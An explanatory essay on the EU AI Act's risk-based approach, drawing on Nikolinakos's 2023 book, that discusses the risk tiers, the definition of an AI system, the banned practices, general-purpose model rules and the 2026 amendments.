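# Nikos Th. Nikolinakos on the AI Act's risk-based approach and risk categories

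## Nikolinakos's book and the AI Act's risk tiers

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and a later law amended it in July 2026. The Act sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for a larger group, requires disclosure in some other cases and leaves nearly everything else alone.

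Nikos Th. Nikolinakos wrote about this scheme while lawmakers were still debating it, in a 741-page study of the proposal called *EU Policy and Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Related Technologies* (2023). He runs the Athens law firm Nikolinakos & Partners and, according to the Delphi Forum, a conference organiser, has advised the Greek telecoms regulator and lectured at the National Technical University of Athens. A second book, published in 2024, covers liability, or who compensates whom when an AI system causes harm.

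### A book from the middle of the negotiation

The longest chapter of Nikolinakos's 2023 book goes through the proposed AI Act topic by topic and fills more than half the volume. Under each topic, he compares the Commission's 2021 proposal with the Council's successive compromise drafts, ending with the general approach of 6 December 2022, which the member states agreed to take into negotiations. He then adds the amendments that committees and political groups had tabled in Parliament, and comments from companies, consumer associations and civil society groups. According to the publisher, the comparison is meant to explain why the institutions took different positions and whose interests favoured which positions.

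Parliament voted on its position only in June 2023, after the book had gone to press, and the final agreement came at the end of that year. Nikolinakos's account of Parliament's position is therefore a forecast, and readers who want the law in force have to check each point against the 2024 text. Some of his section headings end in a question mark, including those on predictive policing, testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions and complaints to the authorities. The adopted Act has provisions on all three.

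Nikolinakos traces earlier EU policy on AI before he turns to the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. He starts with Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics and the Commission's first AI strategy of 2018, then spends about a hundred pages on the Expert Group's 2019 guidelines, a voluntary code of ethics for "trustworthy" AI. He then covers the 2020 White Paper, in which the Commission consulted the public on binding rules, and a draft regulation that Parliament put forward the same year, which would have created a European certificate of ethical compliance. His title for the 2020 stage describes a shift from "soft law" to legislation, and the order of the chapters presents the Act as the legal successor of an ethics programme.

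### Four tiers, or three

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Under the risk-based approach, legal duties increase with that risk. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of the law, lists four risk tiers.

The highest tier is unacceptable risk, which the Act bans. For example, an employer may not use software that infers employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. The next tier, high risk, includes software that screens CVs. The provider of such software (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) may sell it only if it meets requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The transparency risk tier covers cases where people may mistake what they are dealing with, so a customer-service chatbot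 has to make clear that it is a machine. Everything else, such as an email spam filter, poses minimal or no risk, and the Act adds almost nothing for these systems beyond a general duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI.

Under the AI Act, a system's risk tier depends more on how it is used than on its technology. The Act bans employers from using emotion-recognition software on staff, but it allows a border agency to use the same software on migrants as a high-risk system.

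In a guide to Greek technology law in *TMT 2025*, Nikolinakos, Kouvelou and Spyropoulos (2025) name three classes of risk rather than four: unacceptable, high and low. Both counts go back to 2021. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the original proposal as having three classes. Commission officials were meanwhile showing workshops a pyramid with four layers, which a research group in Grenoble discusses in *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024). The two counts describe the same law. One article of the Act lists the bans, another defines high-risk systems and a third sets the transparency duties, but no article creates a class of minimal-risk systems, which are simply the ones left over. The count is three if it includes only the sets of rules, and four if it also includes the leftover systems. The 2023 book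 already grouped the two lower classes together as "low-risk or no-risk" systems with light-touch obligations. Combining them obscures the fact that the chatbot's provider has a binding duty of disclosure, while the spam filter's provider has none.

Most applications sit in the pyramid's wide lower layers, and the Grenoble group reads this shape as the Commission's answer to fears that regulation would hold back European industry. Nikolinakos has a similar aim. According to his publisher, he wants a framework that "promotes innovation and investment" while addressing the risks of certain uses of AI. By that standard, the Act should place its burdens only on dangerous uses.

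### Is the Act really risk-based?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers accepts that regulating by risk is the right approach. In his view, a risk-based law weighs risks against benefits, bases its categories on evidence, keeps burdens proportionate and corrects classifications that turn out to be wrong. He argues that important provisions of the AI Act do not meet that standard.

His most concrete complaint is about Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas that are in principle high-risk. A system's tier depends on its place on the list, without any prior assessment of how dangerous that particular system is. A tool that merely finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III because of the sector in which a customer uses it. The provider can then claim an exemption, but has to document the reasons. Yet the Act excludes military AI and leaves self-driving cars and aircraft largely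 to other legislation. Ebers finds little evidence behind these choices. When the Commission prepared the proposal, it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultation. The Council and Parliament then added items with little explanation. He concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

Ebers also criticizes the AI Act for not properly weighing benefits against risks. A neural network that reads medical scans may be more accurate than a rule-based program but much harder to explain. European medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that the benefit to patients outweighs such a drawback. The AI Act applies to many of the same devices, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the Act allows that argument.

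An engineer can estimate how often a machine will injure someone and how badly. Ebers holds that violations of fundamental rights cannot be estimated this way, because an act either violates a right or does not, and someone calculating risk for society as a whole can accept a grave wrong to one person.

Defenders of the Act have a decent answer to much of this. A fixed list tells a company, before it builds anything, whether the heavy duties will apply. Under a case-by-case test, the company would make the first judgement itself, and it has the strongest interest in a low rating. The Commission can also change the list in Annex III by adding, modifying or removing uses without new legislation, and the likely benefit of a system is among the criteria it must consider when it adds one. European courts already judge questions of degree in rights cases, since they routinely ask whether an interference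 with privacy or free expression is proportionate. A person whom a hiring system treats unfairly can still rely on discrimination law, whatever tier the system is in. Ebers himself thinks that guidelines, standards and amendments by the Commission could fix many of the problems.

The answer is weaker on evidence, because a power to correct a list does not justify how lawmakers drew it up. Lawmakers have since conceded part of the point. The Act treats some AI systems as high-risk because they are "safety components" of products such as lifts or medical devices. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of that term in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They acknowledged in its recitals that the original definition risked extending the high-risk class beyond what the risk-based approach justifies.

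### General-purpose models

A system's risk tier depends on what the system is for. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, has no specific purpose, so it has no obvious tier. One customer might use it to write poems, which would fall in the lowest tier, and another to rank job applicants, which would be high-risk.

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not anticipate the problem of general-purpose AI. The Council's general approach added a short title on such systems in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. Nikolinakos gives the subject about four pages, which is reasonable for the drafts he had but far too little for the law that followed.

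Some negotiators wanted to declare all general-purpose AI models high-risk, and others objected that most everyday uses are harmless. They compromised on a separate set of rules, as the Grenoble guide recounts. All providers of general-purpose models have some obligations. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). In early 2024, only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini had exceeded that threshold.

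Members of the Grenoble group disagreed about where general-purpose models belong in the pyramid. Some wanted them above high risk, since a failure could spread through a whole society. The group placed them below high risk, partly because the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the requirements) before selling it, while the provider of a general-purpose model need not. The group added that the categories can overlap, because a system built on a general-purpose model is high-risk if someone intends it for a purpose in Annex III. The European Parliament briefing has the simplest description. It says the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

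Ebers regards the second half of that sentence as a departure from risk-based regulation. He argues that computing power is a poor measure of danger because smaller models can be just as risky, and he attributes the threshold to French and German lobbying on behalf of two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. He seems right that risk tiers based on use cannot accommodate these models. That does not mean they needed no rules, and the Commission can revise the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products are general-purpose models, about safety incidents.

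### The 2026 review, the Digital Omnibus and the timetable

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for the first review, as Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. The review appeared on 20 May 2026.

The European Commission had consulted the member states, collected 547 responses from companies, civil society groups and others, and reviewed 3,791 incidents that an OECD database recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on data protection and copyright. Around 30% deserved a closer look, and about two thirds of these raised questions about the bans. Ebers criticised the lack of this sort of evidence. It is rough,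 though, because the database draws mostly on media reports from around the world, and the summaries often had too little detail for the Commission to classify an incident or give exact proportions.

The review found one potential gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission judged it too early to tell whether other changes were needed, since the bans had applied only since February 2025 and the high-risk rules did not yet apply. Most member states that responded saw no need for changes. The Commission marked several uses for monitoring, including AI companions and mental-health chatbots, emotion recognition in migration, debt collection and political disinformation. The next review is due in 2026.

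The Commission had already proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, mainly to postpone the high-risk rules, and Parliament and the Council added the two missing bans during the negotiations. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

The European Union legislature gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own confirmation that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 as the latest start for the Annex III uses, but the final text sets fixed dates. It also moves machinery from the Act's high-risk regime to the separate EU law on machines, which the Commission must amend to give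 a consistent level of protection. Ebers had cited the overlap between those two laws as an example of double regulation. Where other product laws already protect people equally well, the Commission may now lift the matching duties in the AI Act. The final text also simplifies paperwork for smaller companies.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. That criticism is fair for the core requirements for high-risk systems, which remain largely intact. But it understates the changes to the boundaries of the tiers, since two practices have become illegal and a whole product sector has moved to another law.

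As of December 2026, commercial compliance guides that still list August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties are out of date.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output |
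| Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The longer the postponement, the more high-risk systems will qualify for a grace period. A system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. However, providers and deployers (the bodies that use the systems) of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

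## What counts as an AI system

The AI Act's bans, high-risk requirements and transparency duties apply only to an "AI system" as defined in Article 3(1). Software outside the definition falls into none of the Act's risk tiers, however much harm it could do. If a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants, a purpose listed in Annex III, the high-risk requirements can apply. If the bank's scoring program is not an AI system, the Act does not apply to it, though data protection and consumer law still do.

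Nikolinakos takes the topics in the same order. *EU Policy and Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Related Technologies* spends about 18 pages on the definition before its sections on the risk-based approach and the bans. The heading of those pages, "Definition of (Trustworthy) Artificial Intelligence", echoes the Expert Group guidelines but doesn't show which draft he preferred. No version of the legal definition requires a system to be trustworthy, and such a requirement would be odd, since it would exempt untrustworthy systems from the rules. Only the first two of the four versions compared below existed when the book went to press.

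### Four definitions

| Element | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Article 3(1), 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of thing | Software | A system | A machine-based system | A machine-based system |
| Technique | Any on a list of three groups | Machine learning, or logic- and knowledge-based methods | No list | No list in the article; recital 12 mentions the Council's two groups |
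| Autonomy | No requirement | "Elements of autonomy" | Varying levels | Varying levels |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | No mention | No mention | No mention | Possible, but not necessary |
| Inference | No requirement | Must infer how to achieve its objectives | No requirement in the article | Must infer how to generate outputs |
| Objectives | Set by humans | A given set | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
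| Outputs | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same | The same, with content as a kind of prediction | The same as in 2021 |

Almost any program produces outputs for a purpose people have chosen, so the Commission's 2021 definition depended on its list of techniques. The list, Annex I of the proposal (*Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*), covered machine learning, in which a program learns from data, and logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which a program reasons from facts and rules that people have encoded. It also covered statistical, search and optimisation methods, which occur in much software that few people would call AI. The Commission could have updated the list by delegated act.

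The member states wanted a clearer line between AI and "more classical software systems". Their general approach, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), deleted the annex, including its separate group of statistical methods. But a recital (one of the explanatory statements that precede the articles) brought back logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods as examples of machine learning, so the deletion removed less than it appeared to. Another recital made a more important change by excluding systems that only execute rules written by people.

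Parliament's version of June 2023, which European Parliament (2024) published next to the Commission's, dropped the techniques. As the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* noted, it followed the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. On its own, Parliament's article could cover a thermostat, which turns the heating on and off without human help. Only a recital about "learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities" kept such devices out. The final text keeps Parliament's general wording but restores the Council's requirement of inference, so the article itself now separates AI from other software.

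### Autonomy, adaptiveness and inference

The autonomy test in the final text is easy to pass because Recital 12 requires only some independence from human involvement. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program has enough autonomy even if a person types in all the data, as long as the program works out the result. Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning while in use. Under the article, a system "may" adapt but does not have to, so a neural network that its developer freezes before sale still counts.

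Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends mostly on inference. In ordinary technical usage, a model infers when it applies what it has learned to a new case. The legal meaning is wider because Recital 12 also includes the capability to derive models or algorithms from data, which the guidelines place mainly in the building phase. To build a spam filter, for example, people label emails as spam or not spam, and the program finds patterns that separate the two. If a programmer instead writes an instruction to block every message containing the word "lottery", the program has inferred nothing, because the programmer supplied the rule.

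A system can count as AI without machine learning if it infers from knowledge that experts have encoded. This makes the boundary between AI systems and other software harder to draw, because people wrote that knowledge down.

### Three systems under the four texts

Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event. A loan scorer that uses it multiplies each fact about an applicant, such as income or past late payments, by a weight and adds up the results. It converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). People choose the formula, and a computer finds the weights that best fit the records of past borrowers. An expert system instead applies rules that specialists have written. A neural network that reads X-rays learns from thousands of labelled images by adjusting layers of numbers.

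| System | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, with the 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scorer using logistic regression | AI: the annex lists statistical methods | AI: a recital lists logistic regression | Probably AI: it learns its weights from data | Doubtful: the guidelines appear to exclude it |
| Expert system of hand-written rules | AI: the annex lists expert systems | AI if it reasons from its rules, but not if it only executes them | Unclear: the article covers it, but a recital sets simpler software apart | Same distinction as the Council's, with conflicting examples |
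| Neural network that reads X-rays | AI | AI | AI | AI |

Only the X-ray reader is an easy case throughout. The guidelines give diagnostic systems trained on labelled medical images as an example of AI.

The guidelines are unclear about which expert systems count as AI. They include early programs for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms using the knowledge of several doctors. But they exclude software that follows fixed human-programmed rules, and they refer in passing to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The most sensible reading is that a program counts as AI if it combines its rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote out in advance. A program that only flags every temperature above 38 degrees would not. But this reading does not explain why the guidelines exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting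 positions with a hand-written formula, even though they list search methods among the techniques of AI.

### The dispute over logistic regression

The loan scorer matters most in practice, because Annex III lists credit scoring and many lenders use logistic regression for it. The guidelines first appeared on 6 February 2025. A day earlier, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that the guidelines had been delayed because Commission departments disagreed over whether the Act should cover logistic regression.

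The resulting paragraph, number 42, is hard to follow. It excludes systems that improve, accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". According to the guidelines, such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026), of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, and Tabea Naeven found two problems with this. First, under recital 12, the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing, so a system that can infer must go beyond it. Second, a loan scorer uses an optimisation method to find its weights, as a neural network does in training, but does not speed up or approximate that method.

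The guidelines suggest that long use is a sign that a technique is only basic data processing. This seems a poor test, because a method's age doesn't show whether it infers or how it affects people. The guidelines also explain the exclusions partly by a system's limited capacity to adjust its output autonomously, which is in tension with their statement that adaptiveness is optional.

Poretschkin and Naeven propose a scale for the influence of data on a system:

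- **Level 0:** people fix the whole rule.
- **Level 1:** people fix the formula, and data supply the numbers in it, as in plain logistic regression.
- **Level 2:** data also select among options that people have listed, such as which facts about an applicant to use.
- **Level 3:** data build the structure of the rule, as in a decision tree, where an algorithm chooses the questions and their order.
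- **Level 4:** data also shape how the system represents its inputs, as in a neural network.

If paragraph 42 excludes regression, Level 1 falls outside the Act, Level 3 and above fall inside, and Level 2 is uncertain. On the other reading, fitting the weights already derives a model from data, so even Level 1 falls inside. The second reading is closer to the wording of recital 12. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. Until then, a bank that relies on paragraph 42 takes a legal risk, though apparently with the Commission's support.

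The two researchers also built a pair of credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard turns a model into a table of points. In one example, a monthly income of 10,000 or more adds 5 points, while two or more payments that were 30 to 59 days late subtract 29. For one scorecard, a decision-tree algorithm divided income and other facts into bands, and an automated procedure chose which facts to use. For the other, the researchers set the bands by hand and kept the facts that passed a fixed threshold of predictive value. They then used logistic regression for both.

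The two scorecards performed almost equally well. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, each would rate the defaulter as the worse risk about 85% of the time. But the algorithm that drew the semi-automated scorecard's bands works at Level 3, so that scorecard would be an AI system even if plain regression is not, while the manual one might fall outside the definition. The test used a single dataset and did not compare which applicants each scorecard would refuse. It still shows that two products with the same purpose and nearly the same accuracy can be classified differently because of how people built them.

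### Broad or narrow?

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Act's final definition of an AI system is too broad. The Commission justified the law by pointing to the opacity, complexity and unpredictability of machine learning, and many of the high-risk duties, such as those on training data and record-keeping, address those features. But the definition sets no minimum level of autonomy and does not require adaptiveness, so a predictable program in a high-risk field can face the same duties as a neural network. Ebers quotes the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, who objects that the Act "indirectly sanctions those that are safer and easier to control". Ebers's paper acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association.

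Nikolinakos goes too far in claiming that the definition covers almost all software. Recital 12 already excluded systems that only execute human-written rules. The guidelines, published after his paper, also exclude ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards and forecasts that repeat last week's average temperature.

A stronger reply is that the definition itself imposes hardly any burden, since the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, a commentary by Linklaters lawyers published by Conventus Law, describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep". It argues that the regulated uses usually need technology sophisticated enough to be clearly AI, and that for other uses, whether a system counts as AI makes little practical difference. Credit scoring is the awkward exception because it is a regulated use that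 usually relies on simple technology.

Banks have made this point since before the Act was adopted. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) cites the European Central Bank's view that credit models are not risky if they use only simple techniques, such as logistic regression or decision trees, under human supervision. Even after the guidelines, the leasing industry was still asking in October 2025 for confirmation that long-established statistical models are not AI (Leaseurope, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This uncertainty means a company may have to prepare for the full high-risk duties without knowing whether they apply.

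Supporters of a broad definition can answer that simple systems also do harm. An error in a regression model can deny an applicant a loan, just as an error in a neural network can, and a model trained on biased lending records can repeat the bias. Parliament warned in its 2023 recitals that "comparably simpler techniques", including decision trees and knowledge-based methods, could leave legal gaps, especially when combined with machine learning.

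*The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reported concerns that the original definition was too broad and might still contain loopholes. A list of techniques can have both faults, since it may cover harmless statistics and miss methods invented later. The final article avoids this problem by not listing techniques. But if paragraph 42 excludes regression, a bank could also escape the definition by having its staff draw the bands by hand, as in the manual scorecard, with almost no loss of accuracy.

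The best counterargument is that this would not be much of an evasion. A bank that replaces a neural network with a hand-built scorecard gets a model its staff can read in full, and making systems understandable is one of the Act's aims. EU data protection law also gives people rights to human intervention and meaningful information when a decision about them is fully automated, whatever the technique. This argument is persuasive about opacity but much less so about bias, since a readable scorecard can still be unfair.

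On balance, the case for a broad definition is stronger, because the Act assigns its risk tiers by use, and a loan scorer serves the same purpose whatever method it uses. Ebers is right that a simple model may not need every safeguard designed for machine learning. But his preferred approach of setting different duties for different designs would address that problem while keeping simple models under the law.

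## Banned practices, and systems with light duties or none

If software counts as an AI system, Article 5 of the AI Act determines whether its purpose is legal. The 2021 proposal contained four bans. The adopted Act contained eight, and the 2026 amendment raised the number to ten. Nikolinakos, working from the drafts, divided the bans into four groups: manipulation, social scoring, predictive policing and real-time biometric identification by police. About 27 of his roughly 38 pages on the bans concern police biometrics.

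*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) explains the eight original bans with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a notice from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

### Manipulation and the exploitation of weakness

In 2021, the Commission proposed banning AI systems that use "subliminal techniques" to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also proposed banning systems that do the same by exploiting vulnerabilities that a specific group has because of age or disability.

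A subliminal technique delivers a stimulus too brief or too faint to notice. In the best-known example, the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have sold more cola and popcorn by flashing slogans for 1/3000 of a second during a film. The evidence that such methods work is poor. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a commentary published by the OECD, cites a meta-analysis that found only a small, statistically insignificant effect.

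Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the draft wrongly focused on hidden messages, because influence is manipulative when the intention behind it is hidden, even if the message is in plain view. A budget airline's website, for instance, selects a paid seat in advance and puts the free option in small print. Every word is visible, but the design relies on customers overlooking the free option. Machine learning makes such tricks more effective because it can find out which customers overlook small print, and when. Cohen adds that the threshold of conscious perception varies from person to person and with tiredness, so a court would have no fixed standard for "subliminal". The companion ban was flawed because it did not cover a healthy 35-year-old, however precisely a system had learned that person's weaknesses.

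The final text is broader. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, sets out the conditions for the manipulation ban, all of which a case must meet:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
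4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.
5. A plausible causal link connects the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply even when a company did not intend to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. The exception is when the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

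Gambling advertisements are hard to classify. In its *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission to treat all behavioural advertising as prohibited manipulation. The group had found advertising systems that label people with codes such as "gambling", "depression" and "bankruptcy". It says the gambling industry uses these systems to lure back addicts with money troubles.

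Suppose an online casino's system learns which former customers are close to a relapse and sends each a free bet at the hour when that person has most often given in. Under the guidelines, manipulative techniques include those that exploit psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. An offer timed to a craving does both, though it is plainly visible and therefore not subliminal. Recital 29 of the Act extends to techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so it doesn't help the casino if the gambler sees through the offer.

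The recital protects common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, only if they comply with other law. The casino would argue that its bonuses are ordinary marketing, but they rely on a profile of someone's addiction. That profile probably contains health data, which a company may process only on narrow grounds under EU data protection law.

Distortion is harder to prove. The casino's records might show that people who received the free bet gambled more than similar people who did not. But honest advertising also influences people, so an authority would have to show that the offer impaired the gambler's judgement too. Harm is easier to prove, because the final text includes financial loss and the recital includes harm that accumulates over time. Under the 2021 wording, debts alone would not have been enough. The casino's campaign probably breaks the ban, but a banner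 offering the same free bet to every adult visitor probably does not.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies less clearly to this case. It now covers people in a specific social or economic situation, an extension the Council's presidency had proposed in 2021. The guidelines' example is an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products, so a gambler's heavy debts might qualify. It is less clear whether addiction counts as a disability. If neither ground applies, the general manipulation ban could still apply, since the Commission interprets it as covering weaknesses outside the listed groups.

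That interpretation and the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques answer much of Cohen's criticism. The final text still falls short because of its harm requirement. Cohen considers manipulation wrong even when it benefits people, because it deprives them of the chance to reflect on what someone else wants from them. An AI campaign that tricked thousands of citizens into not voting could damage an election without causing any one of them significant harm. The OECD commentary proposed adding harm to people's time and autonomy to the list, but lawmakers did not adopt this.

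One reason to keep the threshold high is that a lower one could ban apps that help smokers quit, which exploit users' psychological weaknesses at their request. Cohen would exempt such apps if users consent to each technique, and would otherwise restrict hidden influence based on individual profiles. Authorities could enforce that rule without measuring harm, but it would also cover much online advertising, which lawmakers evidently did not want to ban.

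### Social scoring

In 2021 the Commission proposed banning public authorities from rating people's trustworthiness over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban would apply if the score led to unfavourable treatment that was in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The main dispute was whether the ban on social scoring should cover companies as well as governments. The EU's data protection authorities objected in June 2021 that companies were left out, and the Council's general approach of December 2022 extended the ban to private bodies. The final Article 5 does the same. It also covers scores for groups, and either of the two kinds of bad treatment is still enough for the ban to apply.

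A city that denied a family a childcare place because of unpaid library fines would break the rule on unrelated contexts. A bank that scores loan applicants on income and past repayments normally would not, because the data bear directly on the decision, though its system is high-risk. Scoring applicants on their friends or taste in music would be a harder case. The Act does not define when two contexts are related, so authorities and courts will have to decide.

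### Predictive policing

Nikolinakos had good reason to put a question mark after this heading, because the status of software that predicts whether someone will offend was in dispute. The 2021 proposal classed it as high-risk, which meant that police could use it under conditions. Members of Parliament wanted a ban because they believed people should answer for what they have done, not for what a program predicts they will do.

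The final Act bans using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. For example, police may not use AI to mark someone as a likely burglar because of nationality, address and debts alone. They may use AI to support a human assessment of a suspect if objective, verifiable facts, such as a fingerprint at the scene, already link that suspect to a crime.

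The word "solely" weakens the ban on predicting crime through profiling. Parliament's June 2023 version omitted the word and expressly covered predictions based on a person's location or past offences. Under the final wording, a police force could add one further fact to a profile and argue that the prediction no longer rests on profiling alone. The word is still useful, because without it the ban might cover a prison psychologist who consults a risk score alongside interviews and a full case file. Software that predicts which streets will see burglaries generally falls outside the ban because it rates places, not people, even though it can send patrols back to the same neighbourhoods repeatedly.

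### Real-time biometric identification by police

Some camera systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to a match within moments. The 2021 proposal banned police from using such systems in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions that the final Act keeps in a narrower form.

| | Commission, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for victims | Specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people |
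| Preventing attacks | A specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | Much the same, but a terrorist threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable |
| Finding suspects | 32 types of offence, if the maximum sentence is at least three years | 16 types of offence, if the maximum sentence is at least four years |
| Approval | From a court or independent authority in advance; in urgent cases, during or after use | The same, but in urgent cases police must apply within 24 hours |

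Parliament and the Council disagreed over whether the ban on real-time identification in public places should have any exceptions. In June 2023, Parliament voted for a complete ban that covered companies as well as police. Supporters of the ban feared that people would avoid protests if cameras could identify everyone present. The Council had wanted to expand the list of exceptions to include threats to critical infrastructure. Governments argued that a terrorist or a kidnapped child may be in a crowd for only a few minutes.

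Accuracy also matters because these systems scan so many people. If a system wrongly matches one face in 10,000 and scans 100,000 passengers at a station each day, it will produce about ten false alerts daily, perhaps without any wanted person passing through. The final Act responds by allowing police to use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They may not make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based on the system's output alone. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand and register the system.

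The result resembles a permit scheme more than a ban. Police may use the exceptions only in a country that has passed its own detailed law, and a country may adopt stricter rules or allow none of the exceptions. The ban covers only police use, so a company may still sell the technology. Searches of recorded footage are high-risk rather than prohibited.

### Bans added after the book

Parliament's 2023 position added three more bans that remained after the negotiations. The first prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet or CCTV. The second prohibits using a person's biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The third prohibits inferring emotions at work or in education.

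The two bans from 2026 cover child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people made without their explicit consent. A deployer breaks either ban only by using a system to make such material. A provider breaks it by marketing a system designed to make the material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it if the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. A general image generator therefore remains legal if its provider filters requests and outputs well enough and acts when users find ways around the filters. The ban on intimate images doesn't cover cartoonish depictions, and the ban on child abuse material permits police work and safety testing where national law allows them.

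These bans should be easier to enforce than the ban on manipulation, because an authority does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed or that the harm was significant. For general-purpose generators, they also work like a product safety rule, which is new to Article 5: whether a generator is legal depends on whether its safeguards are adequate.

Enforcement began at once, though indirectly, through the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the Commission used its powers under that act on 2 December 2026 to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of nudification apps. It also published draft guidelines on the new bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Violating an Article 5 ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7%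 of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two.

### Transparency duties

Nikolinakos calls the duties for systems at the lower end of the risk scale "light-touch obligations". Article 52 of the 2021 proposal applied these to chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes (realistic but artificial images, audio or video of people, places or events). Article 50 of the final Act keeps these duties and adds others for synthetic content and some published text.

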